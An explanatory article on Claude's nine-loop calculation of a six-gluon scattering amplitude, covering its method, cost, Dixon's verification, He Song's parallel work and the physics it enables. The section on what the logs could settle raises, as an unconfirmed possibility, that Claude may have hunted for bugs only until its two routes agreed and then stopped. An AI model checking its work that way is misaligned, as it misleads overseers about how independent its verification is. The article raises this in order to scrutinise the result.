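Claude's nine-loop system therefore had about a fifth as many unknowns as the eight-loop system Dixon and three colleagues solved in 2022. Even in the worst case, it would fit in the memory of a good desktop computer. The comparison is approximate, because the real systems are mostly zeros and shrinking a system can make the remaining equations longer.

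To get the smaller system, Claude relied on the duality to find the form factor, although nobody had tested the duality at nine loops. At eight loops, physicists had used it only to convert the finished form factor. If the duality failed at nine loops, the guess would probably contradict the other conditions and leave no solution, but a wrong answer could still satisfy them. The direct bootstrap does not need the duality, so the agreement between the two routes is stronger evidence than a second run of either one.

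Claude then applied the physical conditions one after another until a single solution remained. The duality converts this solution into the amplitude on the surface where the y letters drop out, which has more than 30 billion terms. Each term consists of a coefficient and a word of eighteen letters, drawn from an alphabet of six. The word takes at least six bytes to store and the coefficient another eight, so the full list would fill more than 400 gigabytes. A program therefore has to split the list into parts or store it in a more compact form.

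Claude gave the final answer in the format that Dixon's group already used for its own amplitudes. 张梦然 reports that the files are public on Zenodo, an online archive for research data. *Antipodal Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability* also cites a web page about the calculation, listing "Claude (Anthropic)" as the page's author.

新智元 writes that Claude produced all the code from scratch and avoided every pitfall. The second claim is hard to take literally, since the same article describes a system of equations too big for the computer's memory. 新智元 describes no other setbacks and mentions no restarts.

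### How long it took

The run took several days, and the message about going to sleep covered only the few hours after it was sent. Antipov describes Claude spending those days writing code, running calculations and comparing the results of the two methods.

The figure of 96 processors for a week measures total computing work, not elapsed time. 192 processors could do the same work in half a week if it could be divided evenly among them. The figure covers only the Python programs of the direct bootstrap, not the form-factor route or the running of the language model.

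The length of a run also doesn't show how much the language model did, because the model is idle while it waits for a long program to finish. In a week-long calculation, the model can be active for only a few hours, or for nearly the whole week if it is writing and correcting many short programs.

### What it cost

Accounts of the result give several prices, which cover different parts of the work.

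| Price | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $100 | Processors for the Python programs in the direct bootstrap |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | One complete route, including the language model |
| A few thousand dollars | Both routes |

新智元 gives all three, but it ends its account of the run by crediting Claude with a breakthrough for $100 and one prompt, which leaves out most of the cost. Von Hippel's figure of "$1,000 or so" on 4gravitons matches the lower end of the price for one route.

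The $100 figure is on the low side. It works out to about 0.6 cents for each of the 16,000 processor-hours. Cloud companies sometimes sell spare capacity at around that price if they can take it back at short notice, but their standard rates are more often a few cents an hour. At 4 cents an hour, the direct bootstrap would have cost about $650 in processor time, which most research groups could still afford.

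At the reported prices, the processors account for $100 of the direct bootstrap's total cost of $1,000 to $2,000, and the language model for the remaining 90 to 95 percent. At the standard cloud rate, the model's share would fall to roughly 60 to 75 percent.

Von Hippel also put the language model's share at 90 percent or more, and wrote that this "feels crazy to me". He reasoned that a person could have written the code, and that the project would then have needed only a tenth of the computing power. But he had applied for grants that set aside more than this for a year's travel, and paying for a result seemed to him "a lot more useful than spending it on airfare".

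The model costs so much partly because an agent keeps rereading its own work. AI companies charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and at each step the model rereads the record of what it has done so far. If every step adds 1,000 words to that record, then by the hundredth step the model is reading about 100,000 words to write the next 1,000. Over all hundred steps, it has read about five million words and written 100,000. Companies charge less for text the model has recently processed, and an agent can replace old parts of the record with a summary, but long runs are still expensive.

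Von Hippel's factor of ten compares prices, which are only a rough guide to computing power. The price of using a language model also helps cover its training and may include a profit. His comparison leaves out the wages of the person who would have written the code. A postdoctoral researcher in the United States costs roughly $1,500 a week in pay and benefits, so the price of both routes would cover about two weeks of their work. Few researchers could write, correct and run two separate nine-loop calculations in that time, even with the recipe.

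新智元 bases its prices on what an ordinary customer would pay, so they are a fair guide for a physicist who wants to try something similar. They do not include the salaries of Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma or the time Dixon spent checking the answer. They also cover only successful runs. If only one run in three succeeded, a physicist would need to budget about three times as much for each result.

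Many research grants could cover both routes together, so Claude met von Hippel's condition on computing power whether or not the language model is counted. OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow cost thousands of times more, though von Hippel considered that a much harder problem.

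## How was the nine-loop answer checked?

Physicists can check a nine-loop amplitude with far less work than it takes to find one. Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that Anthropic's physicists "happened to pick a challenge that was particularly easy to verify". He told them to contact the scientists involved before trying any of his other problems, partly so that they would have a plan for checking the result. The answer to one of these, the supergravity problem, could be a single number, the size of the infinity at seven loops, which would give physicists much less to compare with other calculations.

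### Why a mistake would probably show

Claude's system of equations for the form factor had about 76,000 unknowns. Solving 76,000 equations for them by elimination takes about 150 trillion multiplications if every coefficient to be eliminated is nonzero. Substituting a solution into the equations takes about 6 billion, which a desktop computer can do in seconds. Substitution shows that the answer satisfies the equations, but not that it is the only answer that does. It also can't show that the equations are right, which physicists have to check with information from outside the system.

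The one-loop function E₁, a sum of three dilogarithms, shows how such information exposes mistakes. If a program gets the sign of one dilogarithm wrong, the function changes when the particles are relabeled, which it must not do. If the program doubles all three dilogarithms, the function keeps this symmetry but is twice as large as it should be in the collinear limit. If it adds a stray π², the symbol doesn't change, because symbols omit constants, but the collinear limit reveals the mistake, since the constant there has to be −π²/3.

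Some wrong answers would pass all of these tests. At six loops, adding any multiple of the function Z leaves the symmetries and the collinear limit intact. A nine-loop ansatz can contain more functions of this kind, so physicists have to test the answer in several limits.

### Claude's own checks

Claude's main check compared its two routes, which agreed on all 107,053 nonzero coefficients. 张梦然 reports the agreement but doesn't say what the coefficients multiply. There are far too few for each to multiply a single word, so each must multiply a combination of many words in a compact form of the symbol. If both routes give the same coefficients for the same combinations, they also agree on every word.

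This comparison would catch a bug that affected only one route, or a failure of antipodal duality, which the direct bootstrap doesn't use. Two unrelated mistakes would almost never produce the same 107,053 numbers, but both routes could share a mistake. Both assume that nine letters are enough, and both rely on formulas from the same small group of physicists. The same model wrote both sets of programs, so it could have misread a formula in the same way twice.

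The agreement probably covers only the symbol. According to Antipov, there has been only one independent calculation of the amplitude as a complete function, although Anthropic's team checked parts of it in several ways. The constants that the symbol omits therefore have less support than the rest of the answer.

Claude's programs also reproduced the known eight-loop result. Antipov reports that 1,000 randomly chosen coefficients all matched the published values. If 1 percent of the coefficients had been wrong, the chance of missing every bad one would have been about 1 in 23,000. If only 0.1 percent had been wrong, the chance would have been 37 percent. However, a mistake made early in the calculation usually spreads to many coefficients, because the equations link them.

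The eight-loop test can't detect a problem that first appears at nine loops, such as a new function like Z or a fraction too long for the program to recover from the primes it used. Repeating the calculation with more primes would reveal the second problem.

### Dixon's two weeks

According to 新智元, Lance Dixon, who held the eight-loop record, checked the answer for about two weeks and confirmed that it was correct. His group already had tools for checking candidate answers from its own neural networks. Claude used the group's format, which would have made these tools easier to apply.

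Neither 新智元 nor 张梦然 lists the tests Dixon ran. He probably started with the tests he and Liu applied at eight loops, where they compared their amplitude with predictions for five limits: near-collinear, multi-Regge, factorization, self-crossing and origin. The near-collinear limit is the flux-tube region from the bootstrap, and the multi-Regge limit is the high-energy limit.

The origin is the point where u, v and w all go to zero. In 2020 Benjamin Basso, Dixon and Georgios Papathanasiou proposed a formula for the amplitude near this point at every loop order. If all three cross ratios equal the same small number x, the formula becomes

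log E = −(3/4π²) × log(cosh 2πg) × log²x + constant

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine and the constant depends only on the coupling. Expanding this in powers of g² gives −1.5 log²x at one loop, which agrees with E₁. At nine loops, it gives about −580 million times log²x.

To make the comparison, a physicist combines Claude's answer with the published lower-loop results and takes the logarithm. The nine-loop term of E contains powers of log x up to the eighteenth. In the logarithm, every power above the second has to cancel, and the coefficient of log²x has to match the prediction. A wrong coefficient in the amplitude would usually break the cancellation or the match, unless it multiplied a function that doesn't affect these terms near the origin.

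In the self-crossing limit, the polygon formed by the particles' momenta crosses itself like a figure eight and separates into two four-sided polygons. Physically, each of two incoming gluons splits in two, and the pieces collide in separate pairs. Physicists know how the four-sided Wilson loop depends on the momenta at every loop order, so they can predict the terms that become infinite in this limit. In the factorization limit, three of the particles can almost merge into a single real particle, and the process nearly divides into two smaller processes.

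To test the answer, Dixon would have needed predictions that Claude had not used to find it, either from further terms of the flux-tube expansion or from other limits.

张梦然 calls Dixon's verification independent. Dixon did the checking himself, but he shares most of the assumptions behind the calculation, since his group developed the list of functions and many of the formulas for the limits. 新智元 quotes him as saying that while he was checking Claude's result, Claude was checking all of his group's earlier work. An error in the published functions would probably have led to a contradiction, but an error in a shared assumption could be harder to notice. He Song's group, which is separate from Dixon's, posted a symbol that physicists can compare with Claude's result.

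### What other physicists can do with the files

According to Antipov, Anthropic's team published the complete results, reference values and a description of the checks. Another group could use the files on Zenodo to test the symmetries, and to expand the function in each limit and compare it with the predictions. It could also check the amplitude at particular values of u, v and w against the reference values, and compare the symbol with He Song's, coefficient by coefficient.

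Physicists who want to repeat the calculation can first test their programs on earlier data. SLAC's data page has the amplitude at lower loops. *Symbol Representation of the Three Gluon Form Factor* (2024), a dataset from researchers at SLAC, Meta and two universities, includes the form factor's symbol at one to five loops. The most useful new calculation would be a second derivation of the complete nine-loop function, including the constants.

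Antipov reports that Anthropic's team did not release Claude's programs, so outsiders cannot rerun them. Physicists can still test the formula directly, so the missing programs matter little for deciding whether it is right. But if the formula failed a test, physicists would have trouble finding where the calculation went wrong. On 29 September, four days after the announcement, 张梦然 wrote that physicists still had to examine the details of the method independently.

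### Payments and credits

For his checking, Anthropic gave Dixon credits to use its models. It also paid von Hippel for writing the guest post.

Von Hippel answered questions on 4gravitons about his payment. He asked to be paid because he is a freelance writer without a salary, and unpaid work on the post would in effect have used up his vacation time. His rate was roughly in the middle of the range he would have earned from journalism in the same time. He told Anthropic from the start that he would give his own opinion and that it could suggest only light edits. He signed nothing, not even a nondisclosure agreement, so that he could tell readers if the company went too far. Anthropic asked him to clarify a few points and explain more of the science, and he says he did not change his message. He did not expect the job to lead to a longer business relationship.

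A single payment at ordinary rates gives him little reason to mislead his readers. He also had other interests in the story, since Claude had met a challenge he set and used methods he helped develop. But other physicists can test the formula without trusting him.

Dixon had a reason to look hard for mistakes, because his own group had been trying to reach nine loops and could still have been first if Claude's answer was wrong. If he used Claude to write some of the checking programs, though, it could have repeated a misunderstanding from the original calculation. Programs his group had written for earlier amplitudes would not have this problem.

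### What the logs could settle

A correct formula does not prove that Anthropic's account of how it was found is complete. The amplitude would pass the same tests if a physicist had pointed Claude to the right equation halfway through the run.

The evidence for the account comes mainly from Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma. Von Hippel believed them without seeing the model's logs. He wrote that he "didn't start out skeptical", that they did not seem to be pushing a polished message, and that he would look into the logs if he had a reason to be suspicious. His trust was reasonable, but he could not learn from talking to them anything they had forgotten or left out.

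The logs would show any help from people, how many attempts failed, and whether Claude could see the result of one route while it worked on the other. If it could, it may have kept looking for bugs until the results agreed and then stopped, as programmers who already know the expected answer tend to do. If it worked this way, the 107,053 matching coefficients would be weaker evidence than if it had finished each route without seeing the other's result.

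Fable 5.1 is publicly available, so other scientists can test part of the account. Repeating the nine-loop calculation is no longer a reliable test because a model with internet access can find the published answer. Scientists could cut off that access and confirm that the model's training data ended before September, or they could choose a related unsolved problem, such as the NMHV amplitude at a higher loop order. If the model succeeded, Anthropic's account would be more believable, but scientists would still need the logs to find out how much help Claude had in August.

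## How much of the work was Claude's and how much was people's?

If Anthropic's account of the run is accurate, Claude did nearly all the technical work between the opening prompt and the finished files. People had chosen the problem and invented the method, and Dixon confirmed the answer.

### Who chose the problem

Volovich proposed the nine-loop amplitude as a test for AI, von Hippel put it on his public list, and Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma chose it from that list. It was a good choice because the problem had a published method and an answer that is easy to check. It isn't clear whether anyone at Anthropic also tried the supergravity problem and failed.

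Nobody asked Claude to find a problem worth solving, so the run doesn't show whether it could have. In *Claude-shaped science*, another guest post for Anthropic, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude look for problems that suited its abilities. Schwartz built a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct but at first of little scientific interest, and Schwartz had to work with specialists to steer the project toward questions they cared about. In a comment printed with 张梦然's article on the nine-loop result, the newspaper's chief editor likewise called AI a powerful partner that does not yet pose new problems.

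### What Claude inherited

*The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) lists the prior knowledge a bootstrap needs: the types of functions the answer can contain, its symmetries and its behavior in special limits. It adds that physicists sometimes have only "educated guesses" for these. People had supplied all of them for the nine-loop calculation, and the guesses may have been their most valuable contribution. Someone had to notice that nine letters were enough, or that a form factor read backwards resembled an amplitude, and then risk a long calculation on it. Claude started with guesses that had already held at several loop orders.

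Claude may also have started with existing data. SLAC's data page offers the complete list of allowed functions through weight 11, which took physicists years to build. Claude could have downloaded this list or constructed its own. 新智元 says Claude wrote all the code from scratch, but that code could still have used SLAC's list.

Dixon said that Claude had mainly used tools and methods that physicists built over many years, according to *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿* by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (2026). But he was impressed by how well it had read the papers. According to 新智元, he thought that Claude might understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except himself and his co-authors. Few people have had a reason to learn those papers well enough to repeat the calculations in them, so he was comparing Claude with a small group.

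### What it takes to follow the recipe

Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that the problem had "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers". He added that the recipe wasn't easy, and he expected others to be surprised that Claude could follow it with so little guidance. He wasn't very surprised himself, because he had been watching what scientists did with these systems and thought the good ones could now follow such recipes consistently.

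Consistency is hard in a long calculation. Suppose a calculation takes 200 steps and a programmer gets each one right 99 percent of the time. The chance of finishing without a mistake is only 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, it rises to 82 percent.

Anyone following the recipe also has to make some decisions. A paper on the eight-loop amplitude describes methods that worked at eight loops, and some of them stop working at nine. The clearest example is the system of equations for the form factor, which becomes too large. Claude shrank it using the duality and the symmetry from the papers, but the papers did not include the step of applying the duality before finding the form factor. That step is the part of the calculation most likely to be Claude's own idea.

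Changes in definitions also cause trouble. The function E, for example, was defined differently in 2016 and 2019. If a program combines the newer list of functions with a limit worked out for the older definition, the equations may have no solution. The same problem could also come from a bug, a misprint in a paper or a failure of the duality at nine loops. A graduate student would normally take such a problem to an adviser, but Claude had to work out the cause alone.

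Sometimes the equations have too many solutions instead. A programmer then has to find another condition, and a plausible one can be false. One such conjecture would have given the wrong coefficient for the function Z at six loops. An agent that tried conditions until only one solution was left could easily have made this kind of mistake.

On the other hand, mistakes in this problem are unusually easy to catch. A programmer can run the method at two loops, compare the answer with the published one, fix the mistakes and move on to three, so most errors will show up long before the ninth loop. Few research problems come with so many worked examples, and an AI that does well on this one might do much worse on a problem with none. Von Hippel's description therefore represents the physics fairly, although "recipe" makes the work sound more mechanical than it was.

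Claude also had help from software that people wrote. 新智元 describes Claude Science as a system designed to make the model follow rigorous rules. Nobody can tell how much of the consistency came from the model without running the same model outside that system.

### Who decided that the calculation was finished

Claude could have stopped at the symbol, but it went on to the complete function and calculated the amplitude by a second route. If the physicists asked only for progress reports, as 张梦然 writes, Claude made both decisions. Their instruction to keep calculating until told to stop may have encouraged it to continue.

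People decided when to believe the result. Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma judged it good enough to show to von Hippel and Dixon, and Anthropic announced it only after Dixon had checked it. Claude had already done the checks a careful author does before sending out a paper, and Dixon then checked the result as a referee would, though at much greater length than most referees do.

### He Song's group

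He Song's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached nine loops at about the same time, with people doing most of the work. The group already had a lot of experience with the bootstrap. *Heptagon Symbols at Five Loops and All-Loop Sequences* (He, Jiang and colleagues, November 2025) took the seven-particle amplitudes to five loops at the level of the symbol. Seven particles require an alphabet of 42 letters instead of nine.

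韩 describes how the tools for nine loops developed. Li Zhenjie, then a doctoral student in the group, found faster algorithms for bootstrap calculations. Li Xiang, another doctoral student, and Jiang Xuhang, then a postdoc, turned the steps of the calculation into programs the group could reuse. Li Xiang and Jing Jirong then developed the method of applying symmetry at every step. Jing had just finished a bachelor's degree at Ningbo University when they began working together, and started graduate school in September 2026.

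Applying symmetry early reduces the computation, as a simple case shows. Suppose a problem stays the same when u and v are swapped. Any function can be split into a part that the swap leaves unchanged and a part whose sign it flips. For log u, these parts are (log u + log v)/2 and (log u − log v)/2. The equations never mix the two kinds, so a computer can solve for each separately. If a system with 10,000 unknowns splits into two with 5,000 each, each table of equations has a quarter as many entries as the original, and the total arithmetic also falls to about a quarter. The six-particle amplitude has more symmetries than this swap, so the savings can be larger.

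AI had a limited part in the work. He Song told 韩 that AI helped with tedious calculations when the group imposed the physical conditions, and automated some of the workflow. The researchers came up with the algorithms. 韩 doesn't name the model, but 新智元 reports that Dixon said it was OpenAI's GPT-6, and that it calculated some of the constraints within a framework people had built.

On 17 September, He Song, Jing Jirong and Li Xiang posted their data for the symbol of the MHV amplitude from two loops to nine on Zenodo, which also holds Claude's files. By 1 October, according to 韩, the group also had the nine-loop symbol of the NMHV amplitude and the ten-loop symbols of both amplitudes. The NMHV amplitude is the more complicated of the two six-gluon amplitudes, and the results for it on SLAC's data page stop at six loops.

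The group then used antipodal duality in the opposite direction from Dixon and Liu to turn its ten-loop MHV amplitude into a form factor. The symbol has 538,819,472,142 terms, about 322 times as many as at eight loops. That is an 18-fold increase per loop, the same as from seven loops to eight. A badly wrong answer would probably not have fit this pattern so closely, although the count alone can't show that the coefficients are right.

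Unlike Claude's nine-loop function, these results are only symbols, so nobody can use them to calculate the amplitude's value at given cross ratios. The group doesn't appear to have published a paper on the new method yet, so most of what outsiders know about the division of labor comes from He Song and Dixon.

### The two calculations compared

| | Claude's calculation | He Song's group |
|---|---|---|
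| Basic method | Physicists, since 2011 | Physicists, since 2011 |
| Making nine loops manageable | Claude | Li Xiang and Jing Jirong, using earlier work by the group |
| Programs | Claude | The group, with some AI automation |
| Physical conditions | Claude | The group, with help from GPT-6 |
| Nine-loop result | Complete MHV function | MHV and NMHV symbols |
| Ten-loop result | None announced | MHV and NMHV symbols |
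| Time reported | Several days, including programming | Up to half a day for nine loops, with programs ready |

The times in the last row cover different work. He Song stressed to 韩 that the running time left out a great deal of theoretical work, programming and data preparation. Claude's several days included writing the programs, and it worked from the published papers without the group's own tools. The group's preparation also helped at ten loops, which its programs handled within a day after some improvements. The group plans to add the new method to AsymBoot, its software package for bootstrap calculations, so that later projects don't have to start from the beginning.

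Both calculations became manageable through better organization that relied on symmetry. 韩 presents the students' version as a new method, while von Hippel says that Claude didn't need a new technique. These judgments are hard to reconcile unless the students' idea was much more original than Claude's, which is possible, since theirs works for both amplitudes and has gone further. But if using symmetry earlier counts as a new method when students do it, Claude deserves some credit for how it reduced the equations.

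### What the near-tie says about nine loops

Physicists had overestimated the difficulty of nine loops. Dixon had thought a direct calculation would be too hard and was surprised that Claude managed it, 第一财经 reports. Three people with a workstation and some help from GPT-6 got most of the same answer within days of Claude, then reached ten loops by early October, so nine loops can't have been close to the method's limit.

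The nine-loop amplitude had stayed out of reach for three years partly because so few people work on such problems. The two leading groups overlap, since Li Zhenjie now works with Dixon at SLAC, and in April 2026 the two were presenting an eight-loop result for a different form factor. In a field this small, a feasible calculation can wait for years until someone has time to organize it. An AI model that can organize such calculations would be useful even if it never had an original idea.

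The timing may not have been a coincidence, since Volovich had named nine loops as a benchmark in June and both teams had access to AI models that didn't exist a year earlier. It isn't clear whether He Song's group was responding to Volovich's talk or to von Hippel's post, or how long its calculation would have taken without GPT-6. The tedious steps the model took over could have taken the students a few days or several months.

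The near-tie is less informative about Claude's autonomy. He Song's group showed that specialists could reach nine loops with modest AI assistance, so the result was not beyond human ability, but Claude apparently reached it without specialists. One way to measure how much that matters would be to have physicists from another field try the same problem with an AI model as their assistant. If they got stuck, the expertise of He Song's group was essential, and Claude must have supplied something equivalent on its own. If they succeeded easily, both results came mostly from what was already in the published papers.

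Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma could answer von Hippel's questions about the run, but that doesn't show whether they could have rebuilt the calculation themselves. He Song lets his students use AI but requires them to explain, in their own words, which conditions they imposed, why they calculated as they did and how they tested the result.

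## What can physicists do with a nine-loop amplitude?

Physicists can use the nine-loop amplitude to test guesses they made from lower loops, though no experiment can measure it. 韩 describes high-loop calculations as "theoretical experiments" that help separate coincidences from real structure. For example, one relation between the MHV and NMHV amplitudes held through five loops but failed at six. On 4gravitons, von Hippel calls the nine-loop result "a significant next step in an ongoing research program".

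Physicists can also use He Song's results, which go to ten loops, for tests that involve only the words of the symbol. Tests that involve numbers or constants require Claude's complete function.

### Testing patterns from lower loops

Claude's nine-loop calculation doesn't directly test the extended Steinmann relations, because the published bootstrap that Claude followed assumes them and so excludes any answer with the letter a next to b. The calculation does give indirect evidence for the relations, since the equations had a solution and probably wouldn't have if the relations failed at nine loops. To test them directly, physicists would have to build the list of functions without assuming the relations, which would make the list two and a half times as long already at weight 12.

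Claude's direct bootstrap gave the same answer without assuming antipodal duality, so the duality very probably holds for the nine-loop symbol. In June 2026, Dixon and Li expected information from the duality to be "indispensable" beyond eight loops. If they had been right, physicists would have had no independent test of the duality there. There is still no such test at ten loops, where He Song's group used the duality to get the form factor from the amplitude.

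The duality also makes predictions about some of the constants that the symbol omits. Mathematicians can write these constants as words too, with letters such as ζ₃, ζ₅ and ζ₇. At u = v = w = 1, Dixon and Liu found that the word "ζ₉ζ₇" has the coefficient 9,122,624 in the eight-loop amplitude, and "ζ₇ζ₉" has 11,543,472. The two coefficients are swapped in the form factor, as they should be if the duality reverses every word. To repeat this test at nine loops, physicists need the constants in both the amplitude and the form factor.

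Other tests concern which constants can occur. At weight 5, the candidates ζ₅ and π²ζ₃ appear only in the fixed combination 5ζ₅ − (π²/3)ζ₃ when u = v = w = 1. According to the coaction principle, gaps like this at low weight restrict the constants at higher weights. At weight 12 the principle allows six independent constants, but Dixon and Liu found only five, an extra gap that nobody had predicted.

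Physicists couldn't look for gaps at weight 13, where the coaction principle allows nine constants, because the eight-loop amplitude gives only one independent value there. That amplitude has weight 16, so reaching weight 13 means undoing three integrations, and the value of every resulting function at this point is either zero or the same number up to a sign. The nine-loop amplitude has weight 18. Undoing five integrations should give hundreds of weight-13 functions, perhaps with enough different values to show which of the nine constants occur. But if Claude used the coaction principle to choose the constants, its answer can't independently test that principle.

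Physicists can also use the nine-loop amplitude to check whether their list of functions is complete. Through seven loops, the MHV and NMHV amplitudes together required 280 functions of weight 8 that stay the same under mirror reflection. The eight-loop MHV amplitude alone required 286. If the nine-loop amplitude also requires 286, that part of the list is probably complete, and physicists can use it with more confidence at ten loops.

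Some patterns have no explanation yet. For example, when u and v become infinitely large and w stays at 1, the coefficients in the constant that Dixon and Liu obtained at eight loops are all negative. At each lower loop order the coefficients also share a single sign, which alternates from one loop to the next, so at nine loops they should all be positive.

### Where the series stops converging

In most quantum field theories, the series of loops diverges even if the coupling is small. The terms shrink at first, but the coefficients grow so quickly that the terms eventually increase without limit. Planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory avoids the two main causes of this growth. The first is a coupling that changes with energy, but in this theory the coupling is constant. The second is instantons, special configurations of the fields whose effects disappear when the number of colors is infinite,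 as it is in the planar theory.

Physicists therefore expect the series to converge if the coupling is small enough, and they can estimate how small from the ratio of each coefficient to the one before. If that ratio approaches −16, each term becomes about −16g² times the previous one, so the terms shrink only when g² is less than 1/16. The ratio approaches −16 for γ, the series of numbers in the BDS formula. Dixon and Li expect the same ratio for the amplitude because the flux-tube descriptions of both start from the same lowest-energy state.

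The first three columns below give Dixon and Liu's results for E at u = v = w = 1, rounded. The last column shows how far the ratio is from −16, multiplied by the number of loops.

| Loops | Coefficient | Ratio to previous | Distance from −16, times loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9.74 | | |
| 3 | 123.1 | −12.64 | 10.1 |
| 4 | −1,508 | −12.25 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 19,196 | −12.73 | 16.4 |
| 6 | −253,379 | −13.20 | 16.8 |
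| 7 | 3,440,842 | −13.58 | 16.9 |
| 8 | −47,748,905 | −13.88 | 17.0 |

The last column levels off near 17, so at L loops the ratio is close to −16 + 17/L. At this rate, the ratio would take more than a hundred loops to come within 1 percent of −16. Extrapolating to nine loops gives a ratio of −14.11 and a coefficient of about 674 million. Physicists can compare this coefficient with the value of Claude's function at the same point. A large difference would suggest either an error or a change in the behavior of the series.

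The signs alternate because the obstacle lies at a negative value, g² = −1/16, which no real coupling can reach. The function 1/(1 + 16g²) behaves the same way. Its series is 1 − 16g² + 256g⁴ − …, and at g² = 0.1 each term is 1.6 times as large as the last, so the series diverges, but the function equals 0.385. The amplitude can likewise have a sensible value at couplings where the loop series diverges. Physicists can often estimate such a value by fitting a ratio of two polynomials to the known coefficients, and a ninth coefficient allows a more flexible fit.

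Physicists may learn more from the ninth loop in regions where the ratios have not settled. Along the line where u = v and w = 1, Dixon and Liu found that the ratios steadily approach −16 for values of u between about 0.01 and 100. At much larger values of u, the ratios approach other numbers, and Dixon and Li point out that they are still changing noticeably at eight loops. As u goes to zero, the ratios grow with the logarithm of u. Physicists can't learn much about the whole series in that limit from a fixed number of loops, so they need a formula that includes every loop.

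### Formulas for every loop order

They have one for the point where u, v and w all go to zero, the formula proposed by Basso, Dixon and Papathanasiou. It also shows how a ratio of −16 can arise. The formula depends on the coupling through log(cosh 2πg), which equals

log(1 + 16g²) + log(1 + 16g²/9) + log(1 + 16g²/25) + …

The first term becomes infinite at g² = −1/16. Its series is

16g² − 16²g⁴/2 + 16³g⁶/3 − …

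so the ratio of successive coefficients is −16 + 16/L. The other logarithms hardly affect the ratio at high loop orders. This is very close to the −16 + 17/L in the table, although the table describes a different point.

The formula also works when g is large, where the series fails. There, log(cosh 2πg) is approximately 2πg − 0.69, so it grows linearly with g. No finite number of loops could show this, because each loop only adds another power of g². Comparing the formula with Claude's amplitude tests both, provided that Claude did not use the formula as a condition.

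Physicists would like a similar formula for all values of u, v and w. One way to look for it is to follow the coefficient of a particular kind of word from loop to loop. Dixon and Li did this for another three-gluon form factor, with a different source. Near the collinear limit, they took the part with the highest power of a large logarithm and found that they could spell its symbol with just two letters, A and C. The words with an A at each end and only C's between them have these coefficients:

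| Loops | Word | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AA | −1 |
| 3 | ACA | −6 |
| 4 | ACCA | −48 |
| 5 | ACCCA | −480 |

Each coefficient is the previous one multiplied by twice the number of loops, which gives factors of 6, 8 and 10. The next should be 12 times −480, or −5,760. Dixon and Li used data through ten loops to find a more complicated rule for all the words in this part of the form factor. A rule for the complete six-particle amplitude would have to cover nine letters and many more kinds of words. The nine-loop symbol adds another entry to each sequence, which is useful because many different rules can fit a short sequence.

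### Methods for real collisions

The bootstrap has started to produce results in QCD. Carrôlo, Chicherin and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping two-loop six-gluon amplitudes in QCD*, used a symbol ansatz for two-loop QCD amplitudes for the first time. One of them, Johannes Henn, had worked on the three-loop N=4 amplitude in 2011.

In the N=4 MHV amplitude, a single function multiplies the tree amplitude. In QCD, Carrôlo and colleagues had to deal with several fractions made from the particles' momenta, each multiplying its own function. They found seven such fractions for gluons alone in the first arrangement of helicities they studied, and wrote an ansatz with 2,412 unknowns.

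Some of the fractions become infinite at momenta where the amplitude should stay finite. The functions multiplying these fractions must vanish there to cancel the infinity, which gave the physicists conditions they don't need for the N=4 amplitude. Together with the limits in which two or three gluons become parallel, these conditions left only one solution. The physicists then added the effects of quarks and extended the work to the other MHV arrangements.

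The ideas carry over to QCD better than the high loop orders do. The functions in the QCD calculation depend on seven variables instead of three, and their symbols contain 137 letters instead of nine. The physicists also took the list of possible functions from earlier work on Feynman integrals, so their calculation still relied partly on those integrals. They found only the symbol of the highest-weight part, in the planar limit. A prediction for a collider also requires the constants and the lower-weight parts, which have fewer functions but many more fractions. Carrôlo and colleagues consider those parts the hardest remaining problem.

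Even so, their answer contains new information about real gluons. It includes part of the two-loop formula for one gluon splitting into three, which helps predict how two colliding gluons produce a Higgs boson and two more gluons. This process occurs at the Large Hadron Collider, and physicists made progress on it with a two-loop calculation rather than a nine-loop one.

The nine-loop form factor that Claude found along the way has a more direct link to QCD. Through three loops, the form factor matches the highest-weight part of the planar QCD formula for a Higgs boson and three gluons. If the match continues through nine loops, physicists already know that part of the QCD formula at nine loops. But QCD and N=4 don't match this way for every process. For four gluons with alternating helicities, the highest-weight part in QCD is more complicated than its N=4 counterpart even at one loop.

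A ninth loop would also make little difference to a collider prediction. At an energy equal to the mass of the Z boson, the strength of the strong force corresponds to a g² of about 0.028. With that value and the coefficients in the table, the two-loop term changes E by about 0.8 percent, and the predicted nine-loop term changes it by less than one part in 100,000. That is far below the 1 percent accuracy that collider physicists aim for.

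Collider physicists solve similar systems of equations, so they may find the software more useful than the formula. For the eight-loop form factor with the different source, Dixon and Li had to solve for 602,485 unknowns. They used SparseRREF, a program Li wrote for sparse systems, and working modulo a single ten-digit prime was enough to recover every fraction.

He Song told 韩 that reusable tools matter more than the record, and compared the tools to infrastructure for theoretical physics. His group now wants to study what its results at different loop orders have in common, including their links to cluster algebras, a branch of mathematics that helps explain which letters can stand next to each other. Physicists also use bootstrap methods to study phase transitions and the early universe, but each problem requires different conditions.

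## How did physicists and the press react?

Lance Dixon, whose eight-loop record Claude broke, took the news with good humor. He wrote that most theoretical physicists he knew had long accepted that language models would upend physics sooner or later, and wondered only when it would reach them personally. It reached him on 1 September, when Anthropic's team showed him the nine-loop result. According to *Claude完成平面N=4超杨-米尔斯理论六粒子散射振幅九圈计算，刷新人类纪录* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance portal 金融界, he had thought a direct calculation too hard and was surprised that Claude managed one.

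### Scooped twice

Dixon gave two reasons for not being heartbroken, which 新智元 translated at length. One was that his group had been training neural networks to produce candidate answers it could check. Claude gave him such a candidate, though it was not one of his group's own networks. Those networks are transformers, the same kind of program as Claude, but he guessed that Claude was about a million times larger.

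Dixon's other reason was that Claude had used methods he and his collaborators developed. Claude also gave the answer in his group's format, which he took as flattery. A model that worked from the group's papers and files would naturally copy their conventions, which could also explain the format.

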